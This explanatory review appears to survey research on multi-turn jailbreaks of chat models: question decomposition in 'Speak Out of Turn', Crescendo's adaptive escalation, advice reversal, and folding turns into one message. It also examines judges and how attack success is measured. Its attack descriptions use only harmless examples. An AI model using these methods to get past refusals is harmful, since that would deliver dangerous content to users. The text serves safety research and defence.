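# "Speak Out of Turn": Safety Failures of Language Models across Multi-Turn Dialogue

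## Refusal training and the multi-turn conversation

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which turns it into a chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They also train it to decline requests for help with crime, violence and other harm, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

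Most early research on jailbreaks looked at single messages, but people mostly use chat models in conversation. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a multi-turn dialogue has two or more turns, with the model seeing the earlier ones. In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) claim that a chat model which refuses a harmful question will often answer it if the user splits it into milder sub-questions and asks those over several turns. Each reply may be borderline at worst, but together they supply the harmful answer. Later attacks, such as Crescendo, also use multiple turns.

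### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example prompts with the replies they want, and adjust it to make those replies more likely. For a prompt x and a target reply y, training minimises the sum, over the words of the reply, of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns to the next word. If some of the prompts are harmful and their target replies are refusals, the model learns to refuse. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which summarises earlier work, a model often replies safely to about 95% of harmful prompts when refusals make up only about 5% of the training data.

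If the training data consist of single exchanges, x is one message, and the model learns which messages to refuse. In a real conversation, x is everything said so far.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Under the older approach, the grade depended on whether the model had correctly complied or correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes that approach as brittle because it depends so heavily on the intent a prompt appears to show. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical request about igniting a firework compound when the wording resembled an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

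With GPT-5, OpenAI began grading the content of the reply instead. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is r = h × s. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy has s = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward, and a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can get more than either. Yuan and colleagues report that this made models safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. But the scores are based on the prompt and the final reply, so harm that builds up over several replies might barely lower the reward for any one of them.

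Neither approach removes the dangerous knowledge a model picked up from its training text. As Zhou and colleagues point out, alignment only leads the model to decline to answer. Researchers also have not settled on the best way to train refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected by developers with small edits. No method met all three goals.

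### Counting jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack for the single-message case. The attacker wants an answer to a prompt P that the model refuses, and submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic reply to P. The attacker sees only the chat interface and may revise P′ based on earlier replies. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) gives the wider definition that a conversation needs. It sets a maximum number of turns N and a threshold τ, and the attack succeeds if the harmfulness score reaches τ at some turn t ≤ N.

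To test a model, researchers run the attack on each of a set of harmful requests and have a judge decide whether it worked. The judge may be a person, a small classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the judge counts as successes, so 130 successes in 520 requests is a rate of 25%.

One widely used set is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built to test their automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They describe two parts: 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions for it to carry out, on themes such as threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. Later work mostly uses the instructions, and Zhou and colleagues count 520 of them. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt to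 carry out the instruction. Neither they nor Wei and colleagues graded the accuracy of the answers. This kind of attack success rate measures how often refusal fails, not how much damage someone could do with the answers.

Two success rates may also differ only because they were measured differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask what would justify calling a jailbreak that scores 65% better than one that scores 40%. At a minimum, both figures have to measure the same thing. Some studies allow one attempt per request, while others allow many and count the request as a success if any attempt works. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try would work at least once in fifty independent tries about 40% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the number of replies an attack may draw on, and the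 way it searches, can reverse the ranking of attacks.

The judge is another source of error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, and about 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general language models used as judges were mostly right when they flagged a reply, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If 50 out of 100 replies were harmful and these error rates held, the classifier would report an attack success rate of about 58%, and the weakest of the language models would report less than 4%.

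Judges can also mark harmless replies as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and people rated 5,205 of them harmless. This sample was unusually hard to judge, because some of the attacks generate up to 10,000 variants per request and so have many chances to produce a reply that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. It would be wrong to cut every published success rate by four-fifths, but a rate whose judge has not been checked could be far too high or far too low.

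In a multi-turn conversation, the judge can read the last reply alone or the whole exchange. Zhou and colleagues chose the whole exchange because, they say, the harm may not be visible in any one reply.

### Two causes

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed, and most later work, including that of Zhou and colleagues, starts from them.

Wei and colleagues called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would go strongly against the first two. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, willing phrase. Training rewards the model for following this harmless instruction, and a refusal would then be very unlikely to follow the phrase. On 32 harmful requests drawn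 from the developers' own safety tests, this attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 22% of the time. The figure dropped to 6% when the researchers replaced the willing phrase with a plain greeting. A related attack, which forbids the words that refusals normally contain, succeeded 25% of the time, but never when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apology.

The second cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller one, so it can handle some inputs that are unlike anything in its safety training. The clearest case in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in Base64 when it also had to reply in Base64. Its ability to read the code made it more vulnerable than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which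 gave harmful answers only 3% of the time, mainly because it couldn't make sense of the input.

For this reason Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. More data and computing power do not remove a conflict between training objectives, and they may widen the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. Patching individual attacks did not look promising either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained against them, but for each of the 32 requests at least one of the other attacks worked. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot catch a harmful request written in it.

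These are hypotheses about commercial models whose training data Wei and colleagues could not inspect. The comparisons with altered prompts are good evidence that the attacks work for roughly the reasons given, but they do not show what the training data lacked. The models are also long out of date, though *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalization to explain why techniques that a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination.

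### From one message to a conversation

*Jailbroken* left the effect of multi-round interactions as an open question, which Zhou and colleagues took up. In their account, the examples for supervised safety training typically came from single exchanges between a user and an assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, used longer dialogues, but these tended to stay on one topic. The model would then not have learned to refuse when a conversation approaches a harmful goal through several apparently unrelated topics. This is another case of mismatched generalization, caused by the structure of the conversation instead of an unusual code.

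"Speak Out of Turn" bases this picture on published accounts of safety training, which do not reveal exactly what went into the commercial models it tested. The picture is therefore an inference, though a plausible one for the time.

The attack also exploits competing objectives. A good assistant answers the current question, follows changes of topic and uses what came earlier in the conversation. Earlier jailbreaks often pushed the model to begin its reply by agreeing. Zhou and colleagues instead rely on its readiness to keep following instructions across turns, and they make each question mild enough that refusing it would seem unhelpful.

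Long conversations may weaken safeguards even when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This failure differs from the one caused by splitting a question across several turns, but in both cases the model's behaviour on a first message does not reliably predict its behaviour on a later one.

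Safety training has since changed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to interpret a request in light of earlier turns. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The work has so far focused on those subjects, and OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity only as areas it may explore later. The 2024 paper's premise therefore no longer describes all safety training, but it is still relevant.

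A harmless example shows why the problem is hard even for a careful designer. Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt with the prize locked in a safe, and has told its chat assistant never to reveal the four-digit code. According to a printed clue, the digits are, in order, the number of towers on the model castle, lions on the staircase, bells in the clock room and masts on the ship in the hall. Visitors are supposed to walk around and count them.

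One visitor stays in the café and asks the assistant for the code. It refuses. She then asks how many towers the castle has, and it tells her four. Over the next three turns, it tells her there are seven lions, two bells and three masts. A filter checks each reply for the code or any mention of the safe before it goes out. All four replies pass, and it is hard to say that any should have been blocked, since the number of lions on a staircase is no secret. But the four numbers are the digits of the code. Each reply cuts the number of possible codes by a factor of ten, from 10,000 at the start to just one, 4723, which opens the safe.

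Both causes apply here. The assistant's job of answering questions about the collection now conflicts with keeping the code secret. If its designers trained it only on direct requests for the code, however worded, nothing in its training resembles a question about lions. The filter also fails Wei and colleagues' test for safety mechanisms, because it reads one message at a time while the assistant can use the whole conversation.

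Making the filter stricter would not help much. To stop this visitor one message at a time, it would have to block simple facts about the exhibits, including from people who merely like lions. Declining harmless requests in this way is called over-refusal, and cautious filters usually cause it. How much a safety check can see is called its observation scope. A filter whose scope was the whole conversation could step in at the fourth question, unless the visitor asked each question in a new session, a fresh conversation with no memory of the last.

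The attack in this example is easier than most real ones. The four digits can be combined without losing anything, and the visitor knows from the clue exactly which questions to ask. An attacker with a harmful request has no such clue and has to find sub-questions that are mild enough to get answers but still add up to something close to the original request.

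## The 2024 experiment: harmful questions split into sub-questions

In February 2024 Zhou and colleagues tested five commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and Claude-2, and Google's Gemini Pro. They turned each of the 520 AdvBench questions into a short conversation and ran it on every model. They then used automated judges to classify each conversation as harmful or not.

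### Splitting the questions

Each conversation opens with milder questions that relate to the original harmful one but sound neutral or ask for safety advice. The last turn gets the model to combine its earlier answers, and sometimes to reverse them, so that advice on preventing something becomes advice on causing it. Because the material is already in the conversation, the last message does not have to name the harmful goal.

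As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to explain how to cheat at chess. A user asks how a club player can guard against cheating, and then how to tell whether an opponent has cheated. Finally, the user has the model combine the two answers and reverse the advice. The result might be a list of careless habits, such as leaving the board unattended, not writing down the moves, and ignoring an opponent's long absences.

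Zhou and colleagues split the questions in two ways. They wrote the manual set themselves, with an average of 2.43 questions per conversation and a maximum of four. For the automatic set, they gave GPT-4 instructions and some of the manual conversations that had worked, and it produced an average of two questions per conversation. The automatic method needs much less skill, since anyone with a few working examples can have a model produce hundreds more. Besides generating this set, GPT-4 was one of the models tested and the main judge.

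The results come from the companies' programming interfaces for developers (APIs), and the public websites did not always behave the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini Pro through its API in mid-February. On 21 February they found that the online version blocked some of the same conversations, and also some questions it had no good reason to refuse. They guessed that Google had noticed the problem. Claude's website also seemed to block more than its API did.

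### From direct questions to conversations

In the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues asked each AdvBench question in three ways: directly, as a set of sub-questions in a single message, and as sub-questions spread over several turns. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, classified the result as harmful.

| Model | Asked directly | Sub-questions in one message | Over several turns (manual set) | Over several turns (automatic set) |
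|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38% | 17.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 9.6% | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57% | 21.7% | 81.0% | 83.1% |
| Claude-1 | 0% | 12.9% | 49.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 62.3% |

When asked directly, GPT-3.5 gave a harmful reply to 0.38% of the questions, or two out of 520. With the sub-questions in one message, the rate was 17.5%, or about 91 questions, so milder wording sometimes got past its refusal training even in a single turn. Over several turns, the rate reached 56.1%, or about 290 questions. Of the total rise of 56 percentage points, about 17 came with the splitting and rewording, and about 39 came with the move to several turns. The other four models show the same pattern, and each had its largest rise with the move to several turns.

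GPT-4 and Gemini Pro did about as well on the automatic set as on the manual one, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and both Claude models did far worse. Claude-2 went from 22.8% on the manual set, where it was clearly the safest of the five models, to 62.3% on the automatic set, where it was less safe than either OpenAI model. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the jump. A developer who had tested Claude-2 only on the manual set would have badly overestimated its safety.

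Zhou and colleagues also tried adding role-play, a common trick in single-message jailbreaks, to the last turn. The share of harmful conversations rose for every model on both sets, but only by 0.6 to 4.3 percentage points. Chance could explain any one of these rises, because the models' replies vary from run to run, but it is less likely to explain all ten. Zhou and colleagues report that role-play alone could not jailbreak these models. They suggest that other single-message methods might also work better inside a conversation, though role-play added little to what the conversation had already achieved.

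### Disagreement among the judges

The three judges were GPT-4, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, and OpenAI's moderation tool, a free service that flags harmful text. Their verdicts on the manual set were very different.

| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4 | 39.0% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 81.0% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
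| Claude-1 | 49.2% | 12.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude-2 | 22.8% | 13.7% | 0% |

All three judges ranked Gemini Pro least safe, but their rankings of the other models differ. GPT-4 ranked Claude-2 the safest, while Llama Guard ranked it second least safe. On the automatic set, Claude-2's rate nearly tripled according to GPT-4 but fell from 13.7% to 8.5% according to Llama Guard.

The moderation tool's figures were probably low because it had no category for advice on committing crimes, which is what many AdvBench questions ask for. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists the eleven categories the tool used at the time, which covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. When Inan and colleagues tested the tool on text about illegal weapons and drugs, it scored about 0.1 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI added categories for advice on wrongdoing only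 in September 2024, as it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The tool flagged none of the conversations with GPT-4's API version, but this is weak evidence that they were safe. When Zhou and colleagues tried a random sample by hand on the online version of GPT-4, the tool did flag 6% of the conversations from the manual set and 3% from the automatic one.

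Llama Guard's figures are harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues reviewed some cases and concluded that GPT-4 was better than Llama Guard at detecting harm spread across a conversation because it handled context better. They do not report how many cases they read or how often their judgments matched each model's.

Llama Guard's training data gives some independent support for Zhou and colleagues' view. Inan and colleagues built it by taking only the first user message from each conversation in a collection and generating new replies. The classifier can take a whole conversation as input, but it learned from single exchanges, so it may have the same weakness that Zhou and colleagues see in the chat models.

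Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, also found that Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks when they compared judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the successful jailbreaks and GPT-4 missed 9.1%. Their false alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%.

But errors of this size would not fully explain the gap. If GPT-4 was right that 56% of the GPT-3.5 conversations were harmful, and Llama Guard made errors at the rates Chao and colleagues measured, Llama Guard would have flagged about 26% of the conversations. It flagged 13.6%. Either Llama Guard is even worse on conversations than on single exchanges, or GPT-4 flagged many conversations that people would not have flagged. Zhou and colleagues' results don't show which, because they include no systematic human labels. The 9.1% may not apply to Zhou and colleagues'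 judge either, since Chao and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4 with a different judging prompt.

Llama Guard can also be too strict. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared automated judges with people on multi-turn dialogues and found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, raised fewer false alarms but agreed poorly with people on some models' replies, so no fixed correction would convert one judge's rate into another's.

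### Harmful text and answered questions

In the prompt printed in their paper, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a text could harm readers or society, and to rate it out of 5 in each of four areas: violent or hateful content, bullying, false information, and danger or crime. The prompt has no place for the original AdvBench question, so GPT-4's ratings, even if accurate, don't measure whether the conversation answered it.

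This matters most when the last turn reverses earlier advice. In the chess example, the final list is advice to players to be careless. A judge could reasonably call that bad advice or misinformation, but it would mainly make players who follow it easier to cheat. A would-be cheat could learn from it which precautions other players might neglect, but not how to cheat. Both worked examples in the paper's main text end by reversing advice to potential victims.

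Zhou and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that the final answer "may sometimes not be very detailed or may be ambiguous in key parts", but maintain that it gives at least an outline of what to do.

A later paper on judging, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), gives the distinction more weight by treating preventing a harm and causing it as two different requests. Its method gives a language model only the reply and has it infer what request the reply would answer. A model also writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The jailbreak counts as a success only if the inferred request matches the original and beats a majority of the decoys.

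The choice of judge model also matters less with this method. Davis and colleagues found that, for one single-message attack, the method cut the spread between judges from 82 points to 12. It is deliberately strict and misses some real successes, so it would not give the true rate for the 2024 conversations either. It would probably give a lower rate than GPT-4 did, because it would not count reversed safety advice as a success if the advice did not answer the original question.

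The 56.1% for GPT-3.5 is therefore an estimate of how often a conversation contained harmful text. Users probably got a usable answer to the original question less often. The contrast with direct questions is more reliable, because the same judge found almost nothing harmful when the models were given the original AdvBench questions.

### The effect of the turns

Zhou and colleagues claim that the conversation itself weakens refusal, beyond the effect of milder wording. Their evidence is that the rates fell to between 5.8% and 21.7% in the one-message control.

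"Speak Out of Turn" does not state whether the control used the manual or the automatic questions. With either set, every model's rate over several turns is at least 2.7 times its one-message rate, so the direction of the result is the same, but the size of the effect can differ greatly. For Claude-2, moving to several turns adds 17 points if the manual set is the right comparison and 57 if the automatic set is.

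The control also changes more than the number of turns. A single message produces only one reply, while a conversation produces several, and the last can build on the earlier ones. A model that reads all the sub-questions together may recognise their purpose more easily, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' account. But it also has no earlier answers to build on, and GPT-4, as judge, may have had less text in which to find something harmful. Zhou and colleagues report this comparison only with GPT-4 as judge, so it can't be checked against another judge's ratings.

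Zhou and colleagues also argue that more turns lead to more harm. When they grouped the manual conversations by length, from two turns to four, the longer ones were generally more likely to be harmful. Among the conversations that GPT-4 judged harmful, the longer ones also got higher harm scores and ended with longer replies. They treat the length of the last reply as a sign of its quality, and suggest that even longer conversations might produce more detailed and more harmful answers.

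This comparison is weak because the groups contain different questions. Zhou and colleagues decided how many pieces to split each question into, and the questions they split into four may have differed from the rest in subject or difficulty. A fair test would split the same question over two, three and four turns. The longest group must also be fairly small. If every conversation has at least two questions, an average of 2.43 means that at least 57% have exactly two and at most about a fifth have four. The harm scores also differ little, with all the averages between about 4.4 and 4.75 out of 5.

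Conversations in the automatic set are shorter on average than those in the manual set, yet both Claude models did much worse on the automatic set, which does not fit a simple link between the number of turns and harm. The content of the questions and how they lead up to the last turn may matter more than how many there are. Li and colleagues later tested this more directly by keeping the target questions fixed and varying only how the turns were organised.

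### Limitations and withheld material

The first version of the paper, from 27 February 2024, has no limitations section. Zhou and colleagues added one when they revised the paper in October, leaving the results unchanged. They write that they set out to show that the risk may exist and did not try to optimise the attack, and they expect an optimised version to produce more harmful content. If so, a determined attacker could succeed more often than the published rates suggest. They do not discuss the judges there, though the judges' errors may have inflated those rates.

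The researchers also withheld the test conversations and the prompts used to make GPT-4 split the questions, and published only a few of the less harmful examples. That is a reasonable precaution for an attack that needs no technical skill, but it prevents other researchers from labeling the same conversations by hand or running a stricter judge on them.

The experiment is also hard to repeat on the same models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude-1 in November 2024 and Claude-2.1, the version that Zhou and colleagues tested, in July 2025. OpenAI shut off the version of GPT-4 in the study on 26 March 2026, according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation notice*. Anyone who wants to check the result now has to write new sub-questions and test them on newer models.

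## Crescendo and later multi-turn attacks

Zhou and colleagues wrote their sub-questions beforehand and asked the same ones whatever the model replied. In April 2024, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft, introduced Crescendo, an attack that adapts to the replies. The attacker opens with a general question about the topic. Each later message builds on something the model has just said and asks for a little more.

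In the chess example, the user might ask about famous scandals in the game, choose one from the model's answer, and keep asking about it, instead of preparing questions about guarding against cheats. The model supplies the sensitive details in its own words, so she hardly has to name her goal. Russinovich and colleagues think this works because language models tend to continue a pattern and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote.

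Crescendo was first tested by hand on seven chat systems and ten tasks, with at most four attempts per task. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though in two of those a filter on Google's public service blocked the text after the model had written it. The tasks vary a lot in severity, and one is only to write a story in which a character cuts another with a knife.

### The 50-task comparison

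The automated version uses GPT-4 as the attacker, with up to ten rounds per conversation. If the target refuses a message, the tool deletes that message from the target's history and tries another. GPT-4 also judges whether the reply carries out the task. A second GPT-4 judge checks the first one's reasoning, because the first sometimes concluded that a reply carried out the task but did not mark it a success.

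Russinovich and colleagues ran this tool and four other attacks on 50 AdvBench tasks. They ran most attacks ten times per task. In the table, "average" is the share of all runs that succeeded, and "at least once" is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
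| PAIR (rewrites a single message) | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot (one message with about 100 harmful examples) | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack (several turns, written in advance) | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack (several turns, adaptive) | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

On Gemini Pro, Crescendo's average is close to the 81.0% that Zhou and colleagues got with their manual set, and on GPT-4 it is about 17 points above their 39.0%. These figures can't be used to rank the two attacks because the studies used different methods. Zhou and colleagues used one fixed conversation per question, while Crescendo could reword a refused message and start again nine more times. Their judge checked for harmful text anywhere in the conversation, while the Crescendo judges checked whether a reply had completed the task. Zhou and colleagues also used all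 520 questions.

The Contextual Interaction Attack gives a better comparison of pre-written and adaptive questions because it was tested on the same tasks and with the same judges as Crescendo. It scored about 21 points lower than Crescendo on GPT-4 and 40 points lower on Gemini Pro. On GPT-4 it also did slightly worse than PAIR, which uses only one message, so having several turns did not guarantee an advantage. Some of Crescendo's lead may come from deleting refusals, and Crescendo's developers ran the comparison.

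### The model's own words

Russinovich and colleagues also examined what each turn contributes, using a mild task on Meta's LLaMA-2 70b. Because the model is open, they could read the probability it gave to each possible next word. They compared the probability that a reply would begin with "Sure", which usually led to compliance, with the probability that it would begin with "I", which usually led to a refusal.

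The conversation had three turns: one on the history of English swearing, one on the history of a particular swear word, and one asking for a paragraph that used the word, referring to it only as "it". The chance of compliance was 99.9% with all three turns and 17.3% without the first. When the last turn named the word instead, the chance was below 1%, even with both earlier turns.

They then cut the model's reply before the last request down to one sentence and restored the other sentences one at a time. Compliance became more likely as the text grew, except when they restored a sentence calling the word controversial. Removing the most influential sentence did not prevent the rise, so the effect seems to come from the accumulated text.

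This is good evidence that earlier turns can change how a model treats the same final message. But the test covers one harmless task on one model, and the first word of a reply is weak evidence of the quality of the rest. The test also didn't include a version with all the requests in one message, so it can't separate the effect of related text from the effect of splitting the requests across turns.

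### Fixed and adaptive plans

By August 2026 there were dozens of multi-turn attacks. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 of them and sorted them by how the attacker organises the harmful goal. An attack may escalate a dialogue, revise its strategy, explore several branches of a conversation, or split the goal across separate sessions. Many attacks do more than one.

Li and colleagues classify both "Speak Out of Turn" and Crescendo as dialogue escalation. They place "Speak Out of Turn" in the task decomposition subgroup, where either the attacker or the model may combine the answers. They place Crescendo in a subgroup based on psychological pressure and give it a second label because it revises its strategy.

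Li and colleagues measured how much revision helps by running three seven-turn versions of X-Teaming, an attack in which language models plan and write the messages. Against GPT-4o, the version with one fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests and the most adaptive version on 82%. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the figures were 27% and 47%. The most adaptive version also had more planning resources, so not all of the gain comes from reacting to replies.

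Fixed messages can still work on models they were not written for. *MultiBreak* contains 10,389 fixed sequences of two to six messages, taken from earlier datasets or written by language models. Its success rate on GPT-4.1-mini was up to 34.6% higher than that of the next-best dataset. This rate describes a selected collection, because the sequences were chosen for working best on a group of test models. However, a real attacker could select sequences in the same way and reuse them.

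### Reversed advice in a later benchmark

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) built *SafeDialBench*, a set of 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English based on seven kinds of attack. They credit one, "purpose reverse", to Zhou and colleagues. In this attack, the user first gets constructive advice from the model and then inverts it, as the last turn in the 2024 experiment sometimes did.

The benchmark keeps the inversion but does not require the rest of the method, such as splitting a question into parts. Human annotators wrote each message after reading the chatbot's last reply, over three to ten turns. Cao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to models' trouble with negation and reverse reasoning, whereas Zhou and colleagues emphasise how mild each question is.

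Cao and colleagues tested 19 models, including some released after the 2024 experiment. Purpose reverse was one of the three most effective attacks on the four models they examined closely. GPT-4o was notably vulnerable to it, despite having the lowest overall attack success rate of the 19. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 did best and OpenAI's o3-mini did worst.

These rankings are fragile. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the replies out of 10, and any score below 7 counted as a successful attack. In the main results, every model's average scores lie between 6.64 and 8.33, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could greatly change the success rates. The 2026 conference abstract of *SafeDialBench* names Yi-34B-Chat and GLM4-9B-Chat as the safest models and does not mention GPT-4o.

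Each tested model also received a fixed history containing another chatbot's replies. This keeps the test the same for every model, but a model that would have refused at the second turn still has to continue a conversation in which the assistant did not refuse. Purpose reverse may therefore be more or less effective when the history contains the model's own replies.

### Human attackers

People can adapt their messages too. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and others compiled the Multi-turn Human Jailbreak dataset (MHJ), which contains 537 successful conversations from dozens of professional red-teaming sessions. According to *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, against models with strong defences. Automated single-message attacks on these models had success rates below 10%.

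The comparison shows how misleading a low attack success rate on automated tests can be. It does not show how much the extra turns contributed, because the attackers were people instead of programs and also had several messages instead of one. Skilled people limited to a single message might also have outperformed the programs.

### Whether the turns themselves matter

Zhou and colleagues' evidence on this point came from a one-message control, in which success rates fell sharply. Later researchers have tested the question in other ways, and their results differ.

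Li and colleagues compared three ways of making the same requests: asking directly, repeating the request with small changes for up to ten attempts, and starting with safe, related topics and escalating gradually over up to ten turns.

| Model | Asked directly | Repeated asking | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
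| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added at most six points, so what the attacker says matters far more than the length of the conversation or the number of attempts. But repeated asking is a weak control, because each request states the harmful goal and the conversation fills with refusals, which may make another refusal more likely. The test also doesn't try the gradual questions in a single message, so it doesn't show whether their mild wording would have worked without the separate turns.

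In their second test, Li and colleagues put other questions before the harmful one in every conversation, using a published dataset that labelled questions by how malicious they were. These earlier questions became steadily more malicious, came in random order, or were all mild. This is closer to Zhou and colleagues' method, since the questions were fixed in advance. But the final question was still a direct one from AdvBench, whereas Zhou and colleagues use the last turn to ask the model to combine its earlier answers.

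Li and colleagues write that rising order was strongest on all seven models, but their figures include ties. On both versions of Vicuna, an older open model with weak safeguards, mild questions alone matched it, at 96% and 100%. On Mistral, random order matched it at 100%. The clearest difference was on Llama-3, where rising order reached 82% and the alternatives reached 46% and 48%. The test used only 50 target questions, so the eight-point gap on ChatGLM amounts to four questions.

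They also varied how quickly the questions escalated, keeping the number of steps and the end point the same. On Llama-3 the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96%, and the schedules that produced those two extremes differed only in the order of the last two steps. Pacing may matter that much on some models, but the particular questions used could also explain the gap. Either way, the number of turns is a poor predictor of whether a pre-written conversation will work.

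#### The same messages without the turns

Ha and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the idea that multiple turns matter in themselves. They put all the user's messages from each MHJ conversation into a single message, using three fixed layouts. They called the method M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn".

| Model | Original conversation | One message, range over the three layouts | One message, best of the three |
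|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

The last column overstates the layouts' advantage because it counts three attempts for the attacker and only one for the original conversation. Individually, the layouts beat the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in the other six, including all three on Llama-3-70B. On two other datasets, though, one of the layouts beat the original conversations on all four models.

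This is almost the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found, and the judging may explain part of the difference. Ha and colleagues judged only the final reply of a conversation but the whole reply to a folded message, which answers every question, so their judge saw more text in the single-message case. Zhou and colleagues judged the whole conversation, which gave their judge more text in the multi-turn case.

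The original conversations had another disadvantage, because a person had written each message in response to one model, and Ha and colleagues replayed those messages to different models. This removed the adaptation that had made the human attacks strong. The success threshold was also low, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies with the maximum score became less common in ten of the twelve comparisons, so the folded messages were about as likely to get a harmful answer but usually less likely to get the most harmful ones.

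M2S shows that a successful conversation doesn't prove the turns caused the success, because the same words may work in a single message. But many of the tricks in MHJ, such as giving the model a personality or a template to fill in, don't depend on earlier replies. In Zhou and colleagues' attack, the last turn depends on the earlier answers, so combining the questions into one message may weaken the attack more, as their control suggests.

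#### How much of a conversation an attack needs

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed only some of the turns. They took a successful attack, dropped messages from the beginning, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score. If the attack reached score v at turn j, and the last k messages alone reach ṽₖ, then

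H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε },

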